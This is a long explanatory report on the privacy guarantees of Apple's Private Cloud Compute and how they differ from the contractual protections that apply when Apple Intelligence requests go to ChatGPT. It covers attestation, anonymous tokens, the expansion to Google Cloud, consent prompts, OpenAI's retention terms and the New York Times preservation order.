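# Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the limits of its privacy guarantees when requests go to ChatGPT

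## What Private Cloud Compute guarantees and where it stops

Apple Intelligence, introduced in June 2024, is the set of AI features that Apple builds into the operating systems of the iPhone, iPad, Mac and its other devices. It includes Writing Tools, which rewrite and summarise text, as well as image generation and parts of the voice assistant Siri. A request to one of these features can go to one of three places.

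Models on the device handle many tasks. Apple gives the example of ranking notifications by priority, for which no data leaves the phone. Requests that need a larger model go to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a system of servers that Apple designed so that nobody, Apple included, could read or keep what users send. Since December 2024 a request can also go to ChatGPT, the chatbot of the company OpenAI. That path runs through an optional feature, the ChatGPT extension, which according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* stays off until the user enables it. (Apple's older servers for Siri are a separate matter; the digital-rights group EFF has pointed out that Siri, unlike Apple Intelligence, did not use PCC.)

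PCC protects users mainly through technical guarantees, which are enforced by hardware, software or cryptography. When a request goes to ChatGPT, the user depends largely on contractual promises, which hold only as long as a company keeps to the agreed terms. The user's device has no way to check that it does.

### Five requirements and the threats behind them

Apple described the design in a June 2024 technical overview, *Private Cloud Compute*, which starts from the weaknesses of ordinary cloud AI. A large model needs unencrypted text, so the server has to decrypt the request, which Apple concedes rules out complete end-to-end encryption. After that, the user normally has to trust the operator's promises about what happens to the text. Apple set five requirements, each addressing a different way those promises could fail.

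Stateless computation means that each PCC server, or node, must use personal data only to answer the user's request. Nobody at Apple is allowed to see the data, even during processing, and none of it may remain after the node returns the answer. This requirement is meant to prevent leftover copies, since a provider that promises not to log user data might still do so accidentally in a later version of its software.

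The requirement of enforceable guarantees means that PCC's core protections must not depend on equipment that nobody can properly analyse. Apple's example is a load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over many servers. In many cloud services it also decrypts that traffic, and an engineer investigating a fault could leave it recording thousands of user requests. Apple therefore gives such machines no keys to the requests they pass along.

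During an outage, administrators of an ordinary cloud service can log in to a live server with broad privileges, and one of them may copy user data while trying to back up the machine. Ransomware gangs steal administrators' credentials to get the same access. Apple allows no privileged access to running Private Cloud Compute nodes. The nodes have no remote shells, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and the only log entries and metrics that can leave them are of types Apple specified and audited beforehand.

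Non-targetability is meant to stop an attacker from singling out one user. Apple assumes that an attacker might tamper with a server in the supply chain, or break into a data centre, and read what one node is processing. Even then, the attacker must be unable to steer a chosen user's requests to that node. To target one person, the attacker would have to attack the whole system, which is much more likely to be discovered.

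Finally, verifiable transparency requires that outside researchers be able to inspect PCC's software and confirm that the production servers run that same software.

### One request, from the device to deletion

When a user asks Writing Tools to summarise a long note, a background process on the device decides whether a local model can handle the request. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Technical University of Darmstadt, found that users can't see this decision being made and have no setting that keeps every request local. If they have switched on logging, they can later check a report in the privacy settings that lists requests sent to PCC and to extensions such as ChatGPT.

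If the task needs PCC, the device asks for servers, and a load balancer proposes a small group of nodes that are likely to be free. Each node then supplies cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, a step called attestation. The evidence includes a certificate for keys held in the node's security chip and "measurements", which are digital fingerprints of the node's code. The device compares the fingerprints with a public transparency log, a list of PCC releases that Apple can add to but can't remove anything from unnoticed. If the certificate or the fingerprints fail the check, the device sends nothing to that node.

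The device then encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed verification can decrypt it. The systems that relay the request cannot read it. The device encrypts each request for only a small number of nodes so that one compromised node could decrypt only a small portion of all incoming requests.

Apple also wants to limit PCC, which it provides free of charge, to eligible devices without learning who is asking, so it uses RSA blind signatures. In their basic form, Apple has a public key (n, e) and a secret exponent d. The device creates a token m, picks a random number r, and sends Apple m·r^e mod n, which looks random to Apple. Apple signs by raising this to the power d. Since r^(ed) = r mod n, the result is m^d·r. The device divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on m. Apple never saw m, so it cannot match the token to the moment of signing.

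PCC issues tokens in two stages, according to Dittmar and colleagues. First, a service that has the user's identity issues a long-lived token as proof of eligibility. The device then exchanges that token for a batch of single-use tokens through another service, which does not have the user's identity. Each request carries one single-use token, unencrypted, as its credential, along with the long-lived token, which is encrypted.

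The request passes through a relay, a third-party server that hides the user's IP address. The relay sees the address but cannot read the request, and Apple's servers receive the request without the address. This part of the design is weaker than the cryptography around it because, as the German researchers note, it holds only as long as Apple and the relay operator do not exchange IP address information, and the user's device cannot verify that they don't.

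The node decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns the answer. Its software then deletes the data. In case any data remains, the node periodically recycles the memory areas that handle user data. It also encrypts its storage with random keys that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so old contents become unreadable. Apple may keep some facts about the request, such as its approximate size, the feature involved and the time it took, without linking them to an account.

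No cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete what it has read. Deletion depends on the node's software, so the privacy guarantee depends heavily on attestation and on whether outsiders have really been able to examine that software.

### What outsiders have found

Dittmar and colleagues approached the question from the user's end. They reverse-engineered the parts of macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2 that talk to PCC, to see whether Apple's devices follow the published protocol, and built a tool for putting their own questions to the PCC model. The devices do follow it, apart from some deviations in the handling of tokens. The researchers also recorded which features relied on PCC in macOS 15.4:

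| Feature group | Stayed on the device | Used PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Tools | Proofreading, rewriting, changes of tone | Summaries, key points, lists, tables, custom instructions |
| Mail | Automatic preview summaries | Full summaries, suggested replies |
| Images | Image Playground, Genmoji, photo clean-up | None |

The division changes with each release. By September 2026, Apple cited Image Playground as an example of a feature that sends the user's description to PCC.

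Between December 2025 and early March 2026, the researchers ran large sets of benchmark questions through PCC and found that its answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple's claim that PCC does not keep requests, but it does not establish deletion, because a server could store every request and never use the stored data. Better evidence would have to come from the node software, but the researchers report that Apple publishes the compiled programs with only part of the source code, and that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs from source to check that the two match.

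The most interesting weakness is that requests meant to be unlinkable can sometimes be linked. Each single-use token contains a value computed from the long-lived token and a random number, and anyone who holds all three can tell which requests belong together. The damage is limited because only the node that processes a request receives all three, and the long-lived token does not reveal the user's identity. A leak would therefore show which requests are linked but not who sent them, unless the text of a request identified the user.

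Other checks were looser than Apple's documentation and code implied. The servers did not verify that a single-use token was derived from the long-lived token sent with it, and they accepted the same single-use token for two to five requests. They also skipped the signature check on long-lived tokens, which appears in Apple's published source code. These faults affect who can use PCC, and how heavily, more than who can read a request. They are still awkward for Apple, which promotes PCC on the basis that the running service matches its published description. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

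In the *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined how Apple inspects new nodes before giving them the certificates that users' devices look for. It judged the controls effective from May 2025 to April 2026 but gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services. Outside researchers have found faults in the PCC software. In August, Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) reported that Apple had paid a researcher $150,000 for finding one.

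### The boundary, and the move to Google Cloud

A request is inside PCC only if the user's device has verified, before sending it, that the receiving server runs software that Apple has approved and whose fingerprint is in a public log. Under the 2024 rules, Apple has up to 90 days after logging the fingerprint to release the software itself, so researchers may be inspecting a version that has already handled requests for weeks. They can still be sure that Apple has not quietly removed it from the log.

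By this definition, ChatGPT is outside Private Cloud Compute. Users' devices do not check OpenAI's servers against Apple's log, and Apple's system description in the EY report states that requests using ChatGPT "are not processed by Private Cloud Compute".

The definition doesn't cover who owns the building, who made the chips or where the model came from. This became important on 8 June 2026, when Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that part of PCC would run on Google Cloud. In January, according to heise's *After Gemini-Siri Deal*, Apple and Google had said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and in PCC. Many readers probably took "PCC" to mean Apple's own machines.

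Apple developed five new models with Google, drawing on the technology behind Google's Gemini models. Two run on the device. Two more, one for general requests and one for images, run in PCC on Apple's own chips. Only the largest, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia processors in Google's data centres. It handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software. *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, as saying that Apple uses none of the models that Google offers its customers.

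By design, PCC's guarantees also cover requests to that largest model. Apple controls the PCC software wherever it runs, and its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. However, Apple no longer designs all of the hardware. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the project, lists Intel and Nvidia technology that isolates data during processing, Google's Titan security chip, and open-source host software that the two companies wrote so that others could inspect it. Apple adds a tamper-evident ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple bases attestation on at least two independent vendors, so that one compromised or broken chip should not be enough to expose that data.

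A systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* asked what happens if a government serves Google with an order that it could not have served on Apple. If the protections work as described, Google has no readable data to hand over, and altered software would fail the device's check. But Google physically holds the machines, so the answer depends on how complete the protections are.

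There is little public evidence on whether PCC on Google Cloud has its full protections yet. In June Apple wrote that it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. Apple also promised to publish all the binaries, give researchers access to live nodes and update its security guide later in the year. The preview ended with the release of iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Here’s every security fix included in iOS 27 and iPadOS 27*). As of early December, Apple does not appear to have announced that the full protections are in place, or that the binaries and the guide's Google Cloud chapter are out. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows edits to the guide in July and August and describes neither as adding Google Cloud, but it comes from an automated tracker and is therefore weak evidence.

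Apple may still deliver by the end of the year, as it has done before. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* made the original guide and research tools public in October 2024, about four months after the first announcement. Until something similar happens for Google Cloud, outsiders have far less information about the nodes there than about Apple's own, and Apple has only promised to meet the "published" half of the definition.

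Google Cloud also receives some data outside PCC, which has caused some confusion. In July 2026 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data* described a new request for permission to send data to Google Cloud, and connected it with the PCC expansion. Cult of Mac's *Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone's AI features* treated the two as unrelated, and Apple's later documentation supports that reading. Apple's *Pages & Privacy*, dated 17 November 2026, states that certain features of the Creator Studio subscription send content to OpenAI or Google Cloud as third parties. Apple hides the user's IP address from both companies, and their contracts forbid them to train on the content, or to store it unless the law requires them to. Google's data centres can therefore receive some requests under PCC's technical guarantees and others under terms much closer to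 those that govern ChatGPT.

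## How a request reaches ChatGPT and what the user agrees to

A request that goes to ChatGPT loses PCC's technical guarantees, so Apple relies heavily on the user's permission. In the December 2025 version of its legal page on the ChatGPT extension, Apple promises users they "will be asked before any of your information is shared", but the detailed rules on the same page include two cases in which Siri sends a request without asking.

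### The steps of the hand-off

The ChatGPT extension is off by default, so the user first has to enable it in the settings. They must be at least 13, or older where their country requires it, and Screen Time settings can block the extension altogether. During setup they choose whether to sign in to a ChatGPT account, which affects what OpenAI may keep. Siri can suggest the extension when someone makes a request, and Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains how to stop these suggestions with a separate switch called Setup Prompts.

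Once the extension is on, Siri analyses what the user says or types. A request that names ChatGPT, such as "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem", goes straight to ChatGPT. For other requests, Siri assesses whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer and, if so, asks the user whether to use it. If the user turns off the Confirm ChatGPT Requests setting, Siri's software determines which of these requests go to OpenAI without asking the user.

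Writing Tools and visual intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera sees, each have their own way to send a request to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, a Writing Tools user selects Compose, describes the text they want and sends the request. The summary command used PCC when Dittmar and colleagues tested it, so two Writing Tools commands can send text to different companies under very different protections. In visual intelligence, the user points the camera at something and taps Ask, which sends the image to ChatGPT.

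At least on version 26 of Apple's systems, Siri always asks before sending photos or files to ChatGPT, even if the user has turned off confirmation for other requests. This assurance comes from a paragraph about version 26 on OpenAI's current help page. An earlier edition of the page included the same assurance for files. Apple's legal page doesn't mention the exception where it explains how to turn confirmation off.

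The rules changed again with iOS 27, which brought a beta of a new assistant called Siri AI. Apple initially released it only in English and not on iPhones in the European Union. Users of Siri AI cannot turn confirmation off. They have to ask for ChatGPT before a prompt, photo or file goes to it, and that request seems to serve as the confirmation.

| System | Can the user turn off confirmation? | Photos and files |
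|---|---|---|
| Version 26 | Yes | Siri still asks, according to OpenAI |
| Version 27 without Siri AI | Yes | Unclear |
| Version 27 with Siri AI | No | Sent only after the user asks for ChatGPT |

With the default settings, Apple's promise is close to accurate, because Siri asks before using ChatGPT unless the user has already asked for it by name. For someone who has turned confirmation off, the promise is true only in the sense that they agreed once, perhaps months ago, to stop being asked. Apple's iPhone guide states the promise and the exception in consecutive sentences.

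During the iOS 27 beta, 9to5Mac found that the Siri app offered ChatGPT as an alternative even when the extension was off. The menu entry does not show that any data left the device, but it is confusing in a system that depends on people knowing what they have enabled.

### What the user knows when agreeing

A user who enables the ChatGPT extension agrees in general to its use before knowing what they will ask. A user who approves a single request is better informed, because they have just written the question and know who will receive it. Neither step ensures that the user understands what an attachment contains.

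Apple's legal page states that attachments, including the contents of documents, go to ChatGPT with the request. According to Apple, Siri asks whether the user would like to use ChatGPT. A tenant who attaches a rental contract to ask how much notice it requires may approve the request with only that clause in mind, even if the file also contains bank details, signatures and the landlord's home address. An extra question about the file gives the tenant time to think, but they still have to remember what is in it.

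Apple leaves the choice to send a document or photo to ChatGPT entirely to the user, and its legal page does not mention other people who appear in the file. In practice, the user consents for all of them, including a landlord named in a contract, and most will never hear about it. The same thing happens when somebody uploads a contract to ChatGPT's website, so Apple did not create the problem, but it has made the upload easier.

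PCC also processes other people's data without asking them, but this is less serious because its guarantees apply no matter whose data it is. With ChatGPT, the landlord's privacy depends on terms that Apple agreed with OpenAI or, if the tenant has signed in, on the tenant's own account settings. The landlord can hardly be said to have consented in any useful sense. A careful tenant could ask the landlord first or remove the parts that ChatGPT doesn't need, but no step in the hand-off encourages this.

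Consent also means less when refusing leaves users with a worse product. The campaign group S.T.O.P. made this objection in January 2025 in *Apple unintelligent for linking Siri to ChatGPT*, which accused Apple of making users choose between a lesser product and handing over personal data. The group overstated what agreeing requires, since the extension works without a ChatGPT account or subscription. Its main point was fair at the time, because the old Siri offered little help with hard questions without ChatGPT. The point is weaker now that Apple has larger models of its own and Siri can search the web for current information. But people who can't get Siri AI, including iPhone users in the European Union, still face a similar choice.

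### No question before PCC, and a log afterwards

Apple describes no permission prompt before a request goes to PCC. It could justify treating PCC differently from ChatGPT on the grounds that users have little to approve if nobody can read or keep their requests. This is reasonable as long as the guarantees hold. But users don't get a prompt for PCC servers on Google Cloud either, which makes the limited public evidence about those servers more of a problem.

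An optional log in the privacy settings, which Apple now calls the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, lets users review their requests afterwards. They choose the period it covers and can export it as a file. According to Apple's privacy page of September 2026, the report includes PCC requests that began on an Apple Watch. Apple previously named ChatGPT when describing requests to outside services, but the current page uses the broader term "Apple Intelligence Extensions".

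The report is a limited check on consent. The user must have turned it on beforehand, and it may miss recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. By the time a ChatGPT request appears in it, OpenAI has already received the data. The landlord gets no information from the report because it is a log on the tenant's device.

### AppleStorm and the Siri servers

Apple's description of the report does not mention requests to its older Siri servers, which also handle dictation and search. Research by Yoav Magid of Lumia Security suggests that this omission is significant. Lumia sells software that monitors how companies' employees use AI, and its post about the research ends with a sales pitch, so it had a commercial interest in alarming results. Still, the post describes the method in enough detail for others to try it.

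In *AppleStorm*, Magid (2025) routed Siri's traffic through a proxy, a program that can intercept and decrypt it, on a Mac running macOS Sequoia with Apple Intelligence enabled. This did not work for every connection, because some of Siri's traffic uses certificate pinning, where the software accepts only a particular certificate or key from the server. Magid got around this by changing Siri's process on his own machine to skip the check. The method can show what Apple receives, but not what Apple does with it. It also doesn't let a stranger on the network read Siri's traffic.

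Simple requests, such as asking the time, produced no network activity. A question about the weather sent data to two Siri servers, one for dictation and one for search. The data included the Mac's precise location, which users can choose not to share with Siri. It also included a list of installed weather apps, one of which was inside a Windows virtual machine. Siri also sent Apple the names of open apps and details of audio on the device.

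The important finding about ChatGPT was that when a user asked it a question through Siri, the request went to Siri servers as well as to the Apple service that handles extensions. Magid considered the copy sent to Siri servers redundant for the user. In his post, he describes this duplication as the general behaviour of ChatGPT requests made through Siri. In the slides for his talk at the Black Hat security conference, he wrote more cautiously that "some requests" are duplicated and named Siri's search service as the recipient. The slides' wording is safer to rely on.

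The post is also inconsistent about the main route. It lists the extensions service separately from PCC, with its own domain, but later says an "ask ChatGPT" question goes to PCC. The slides don't resolve this, since they label the extensions domain "PCC" but give other domains for PCC itself. Apple's system description in the EY report is clearer and puts ChatGPT requests outside PCC. Magid may have been using "PCC" loosely for Apple's newer AI infrastructure.

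Apple states on its ChatGPT legal page that it collects information about a request when someone uses ChatGPT in Siri, but leaves the details to its Siri policy. The February 2026 version of that policy, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, states that Apple stores transcripts of Siri interactions and may use them for up to two years. Apple files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and has no link to the user's account.

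It is less clear whether this default covers the text of ChatGPT requests. The ChatGPT page treats the transcript as additional data, which Apple may log if the user has opted in to the Improve Siri and Dictation programme. For users who have opted in, Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, clearly allows Apple to store all their Siri requests to ChatGPT, including audio recordings and transcripts. Someone who agrees to send a question to OpenAI may therefore also be giving Apple a copy to keep, although Siri asks only about using ChatGPT.

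Magid similarly found that when he dictated a WhatsApp message to Siri, Apple's servers received the text, the recipient's phone number and other identifiers. This continued after he withdrew Siri's permission to learn from WhatsApp. Siri could still send the message when he blocked the connection to Apple's servers, so it did not need Apple to have a copy. CyberScoop quoted him as saying, "I'm not quite sure why this communication is necessary." The finding applies only to messages sent through Siri, but it is a problem for apps that promise end-to-end encryption.

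Magid says that after he reported the problem in February 2025, Apple acknowledged it in March and said it would work towards a fix. In July, by his account, Apple instead told him that the issue had nothing to do with Apple Intelligence, and blamed the way third-party services such as WhatsApp used SiriKit, Apple's toolkit for connecting apps to Siri. This explanation is weak, because Magid saw the same behaviour with Apple's own iMessage and with a test app he built from Apple's documentation.

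Siri servers are outside PCC, and Apple has said so too, but users had no practical way to tell which system would handle their request. "What is the weather today?" went to Siri servers under one privacy policy, but adding "ask ChatGPT" to the start of the question sent it by a different route under a different policy.

The study tested Siri as it worked in 2025, and its results may not apply to Siri AI. Apple's September 2026 privacy page lists getting things done with Siri among the features that Apple Intelligence powers, and those features may use PCC.

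### ChatGPT's place in iOS 27, and other chatbots

Apple still offers the ChatGPT extension in iOS 27, and its current iPhone guide lists no other. On 5 June 2026, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* reported, citing Bloomberg, that users would be able to choose any AI provider that supported a new feature called Extensions. Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* noted on 10 June that Apple had not announced the feature at its developer conference that month.

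Parts of the system exist in Apple's software. In September, AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) described code that would let users replace Siri AI with an alternative, and TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) described a hidden settings page for choosing the model. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri-Unterbau*, traced the discovery to a developer known as "pdfu", who found private interfaces in iOS 27 and the new macOS through which an app could provide its own Siri extension or replace the server model that Siri AI uses. Apple had not opened these interfaces to the public at the time, and does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

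The current consent rules and privacy terms apply to ChatGPT. They may not carry over to Claude or Gemini, because Apple's promises about storage and training concern what OpenAI must do. Replacing Siri's server model with an outside company's model would be a bigger change than adding another extension. Siri AI users now have to ask for ChatGPT before anything is sent to it. After such a replacement, a single choice in the settings would presumably send ordinary requests to the outside company by default instead of to PCC.

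## What OpenAI receives and what it may keep

OpenAI receives the user's request in readable form, along with any attachments. Apple also sends the user's time zone, country, device type, language and the feature they were using, such as Writing Tools. It hides the user's IP address but uses it to work out a general location, which it sends to OpenAI. Apple says OpenAI needs the location for purposes such as preventing fraud and complying with the law, and the other details to give accurate and relevant answers.

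In an earlier version of its legal page, dated 13 May 2025, Apple told people without a ChatGPT account that "only the request and attachments" would go to ChatGPT. "Only" was too strong, since the same paragraph mentioned the general location. The version dated 12 December 2025 lists the five extra details and applies the list to everyone. The two versions don't show whether Apple had begun to send more data or had only begun to describe it fully.

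The December version also broadened a promise. In May, Apple wrote that OpenAI must not store the user's "request" or train on it. In December, Apple changed "request" to "information", which seems to include details such as the location. However, Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*, part of the current guide for macOS 27, still uses "request". This is probably loose drafting, but it leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI may keep the device type and location sent with a request whose text it must discard.

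### What hiding the IP address achieves

An internet provider can usually match an IP address to a subscriber, and a company that sees the same address twice can guess that the same household made both visits. Without the address, OpenAI can't easily connect a request made through Siri with the same person's visits to ChatGPT's website. Anyone who later obtained OpenAI's records would also have no address to take to the internet provider. This is a real benefit for someone who asks an ordinary question without an account.

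Hiding the user's IP address does little for someone whose request identifies them. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a job application has usually supplied their name, phone number and employer. The other details OpenAI receives can also help narrow down who the user is, for instance when a person writes in a language that few people in their region speak. If the user has signed in, OpenAI already knows whose account it is and would learn little more from the IP address.

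In PCC, hiding the address is one of several protections. Even if the relay operator gave Apple a user's address, Apple could not read the request. But if Apple failed to hide the address on the way to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have both the address and the text of the request.

### Three sets of terms

What OpenAI may do with a request depends on how the user reaches ChatGPT. The terms are strictest for people who use the extension without an account. Apple says OpenAI must process their information only to fulfil the request, must not train models on it, and must not store it or the response unless required by law.

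OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*, an undated help page written for iOS 18, confirms most of this. It describes the purpose a little more broadly, as providing "a safe response" and complying with the law, which suggests that OpenAI also checks requests for safety. OpenAI has made a similar point about training in court, arguing that users must link an account before it can train on their data, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*. This adds some weight to the promise, because OpenAI would risk penalties for making a false statement to a judge.

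Once a user signs in, the user's account settings and OpenAI's own policies replace the terms that Apple negotiated. OpenAI may log the request, attachments and session history, and may train on them. It also saves the conversation in the account's chat history. The user can turn off training with the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. If the user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. Business accounts have separate terms. A paying subscriber who signs in to use better models can end up with weaker privacy than someone without an account.

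The strict terms also stop applying, even without a linked account, when someone continues a conversation in the ChatGPT app or on its website. OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy then applies. Its help page doesn't distinguish between what the person sent through Apple and what they add afterwards, so the safest assumption is that the policy covers the whole conversation. The device presumably also connects to OpenAI directly then, without Apple hiding its IP address.

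Suppose a patient photographs a hospital letter and asks what the diagnosis means. The letter gives the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number, so hiding the IP address barely conceals their identity. The table shows what happens to the letter on each route. For routes that use a ChatGPT account, it assumes a personal one.

| Route | Who can read the letter | Who may store it | May it train models? | What enforces this |
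|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC | The node, while it answers | Nobody | No | Hardware, cryptography and node software that the device verifies before sending |
| ChatGPT without an account | OpenAI | Nobody, unless the law requires OpenAI to store it | No | Apple's contract with OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, signed in | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, if the account settings allow it | OpenAI's policies and the user's settings |
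| Continued in ChatGPT's app or website | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, if the user's settings allow it | OpenAI's policies and the user's settings |

For a patient without an account, PCC and ChatGPT lead to nearly the same answers on storage and training. The difference is in the last column, since the patient's phone cannot check OpenAI's promise. (If the patient asks through Siri, Apple's Siri servers may also receive a copy of the request, which the table leaves out.)

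The terms also vary by product. In Xcode, Apple's program for writing software, the same limits apply to people who use ChatGPT without an account. But Apple's *Intelligence in Xcode & Privacy*, dated 3 February 2026, warns that none of those limits apply when a developer uses OpenAI's agentic coding tool, a program that can read a project and run code by itself. A developer could easily assume that the same rules cover both OpenAI products in Xcode.

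### When the law requires storage

Apple does not specify which laws could require OpenAI to store a request, or promise to tell users when one does. Some such exception is unavoidable, because a contract can't release a company from a court order. Events in 2025 showed how much the exception might cover.

The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on their articles and that people used ChatGPT to read those articles without paying. They wanted ChatGPT's records as evidence, and argued that users who had got around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of these records.

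Wang changed course on 13 May. Her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

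OpenAI (2025) disputed that inference in its objection of 3 June, arguing that the publishers had shown no example of a user deleting chats to cover their tracks. It added that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims. EFF also criticised the order, pointing out that hackers can steal retained data and companies can disclose it to the police.

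OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT as covered by the order, along with most use of the API, through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. The Enterprise and Edu versions were exempt, as were API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their requests.

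OpenAI told the court that it had preserved text prompts and outputs, and that the court had limited the order to what OpenAI could already preserve. If the order covered a patient's chat, OpenAI would therefore have preserved the patient's question and an answer explaining the diagnosis, but might not have preserved a photographed medical letter.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them news sites.

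Later that month OpenAI described the remaining data as a limited set from April to September 2025. The data begins before the order, presumably because chats that users deleted in April had not yet been erased when the order was issued. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the data. OpenAI does not appear to have announced since then that it has deleted the data.

The publishers also demanded 20 million of the conversations themselves, and OpenAI fought the demand and lost. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company complied after a process "intended to remove or mask" personal information, and under controls on copying. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* reported that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced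 a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. The case was still going on in autumn 2026. Another company's lawyers can therefore see conversations that OpenAI stores, even when the users have no part in the dispute.

### Were requests through Apple covered?

No public source settles this. The court's orders, OpenAI's objection and its public answers to users do not mention the integration with Apple.

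The order probably covered people who had signed in to a Free, Plus or Pro account, because OpenAI saves their Apple conversations in the same chat history as their others and the order does not distinguish between them. OpenAI most likely preserved any chat that such a user deleted in June 2025, unless it came from one of the exempt European countries.

It is less clear whether the order covered requests from people without an account. OpenAI described the consumer service covered by the order as one that anybody could use without logging in, which might include someone asking through Siri. Apple's terms would have allowed OpenAI to store these requests if a court required it. But the order applied to logs that OpenAI "would otherwise" have deleted, so if OpenAI never logged these requests, it had nothing to preserve. OpenAI gave this reason for treating API customers with zero data retention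 as unaffected. It made a similar promise to Apple, so these requests were probably outside the order. However, users had no way to check, and neither company appears to have reassured them publicly.

A court could make a similar demand of Apple for PCC, but Apple would have no stored requests to preserve. To start storing them, Apple would have to change the node software and log the new version publicly, where researchers could notice it. OpenAI can start keeping ChatGPT requests without changing anything that the user's device checks.

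### What is public about the contract

Apple and OpenAI do not appear to have published their agreement, but Apple has summarized what OpenAI "must" and "must not" do, and OpenAI has published a shorter version of the same promises. Litigation revealed another term, which matters for competition but does little for privacy. MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025) quotes a court filing in which Apple describes the agreement as "expressly not exclusive".

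Apple's summary omits information that would be more useful, such as whether Apple may inspect OpenAI's systems, what OpenAI would owe if it kept data it should have discarded, and whether OpenAI would have to tell Apple about a court order. It is also unclear whether users could enforce any of the terms themselves.

An outside audit could make up for some of this, but neither company mentions one in its privacy information about the extension. The EY report doesn't cover ChatGPT requests, because they are outside PCC. OpenAI told the court in the New York Times case that its API complied with SOC 2 Type 2, a standard under which accountants examine a company's controls over a period of time. That is some evidence of good general security, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI discards requests from Apple users. An auditor would have to test that to answer Elon Musk's complaint that Apple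 cannot know what OpenAI does with the data.

The two companies have also fallen out. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly mulls taking Apple to court over ChatGPT’s Siri integration* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was unhappy that the partnership had brought in fewer subscribers than it hoped, and was considering formally notifying Apple that it had breached the contract. Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July, accusing it of stealing trade secrets for OpenAI's own hardware, according to ABC News' *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026).

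The lawsuit between Apple and OpenAI could help users a little, because it gives Apple a strong reason to pursue any breach of the privacy terms it finds. It also makes the arrangement less stable, because the terms for people without a ChatGPT account last only as long as both companies keep them in force. Apple still states these terms in its macOS 27 guide, so the lawsuit does not seem to have changed them.

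## Elon Musk's objections and the meaning of "end-to-end" privacy

Elon Musk attacked the ChatGPT integration on 10 June 2024, the day Apple announced it and six months before its release. *Elon Musk says he’ll lock iPhones in an electromagnetic cage* (Pringle, 2024) collects his posts on X. Musk threatened to ban Apple devices at his companies if Apple integrated OpenAI "at the OS level", calling this an "unacceptable security violation". Visitors would have to leave their Apple devices at the door in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. He also wrote that Apple had "no clue what's actually going on once they hand your data over to OpenAI" and was selling its users "down the river".

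In his posts, Musk claims that the integration gives OpenAI access at the operating-system level, that Apple cannot verify what OpenAI does, and that Apple has therefore betrayed its users. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

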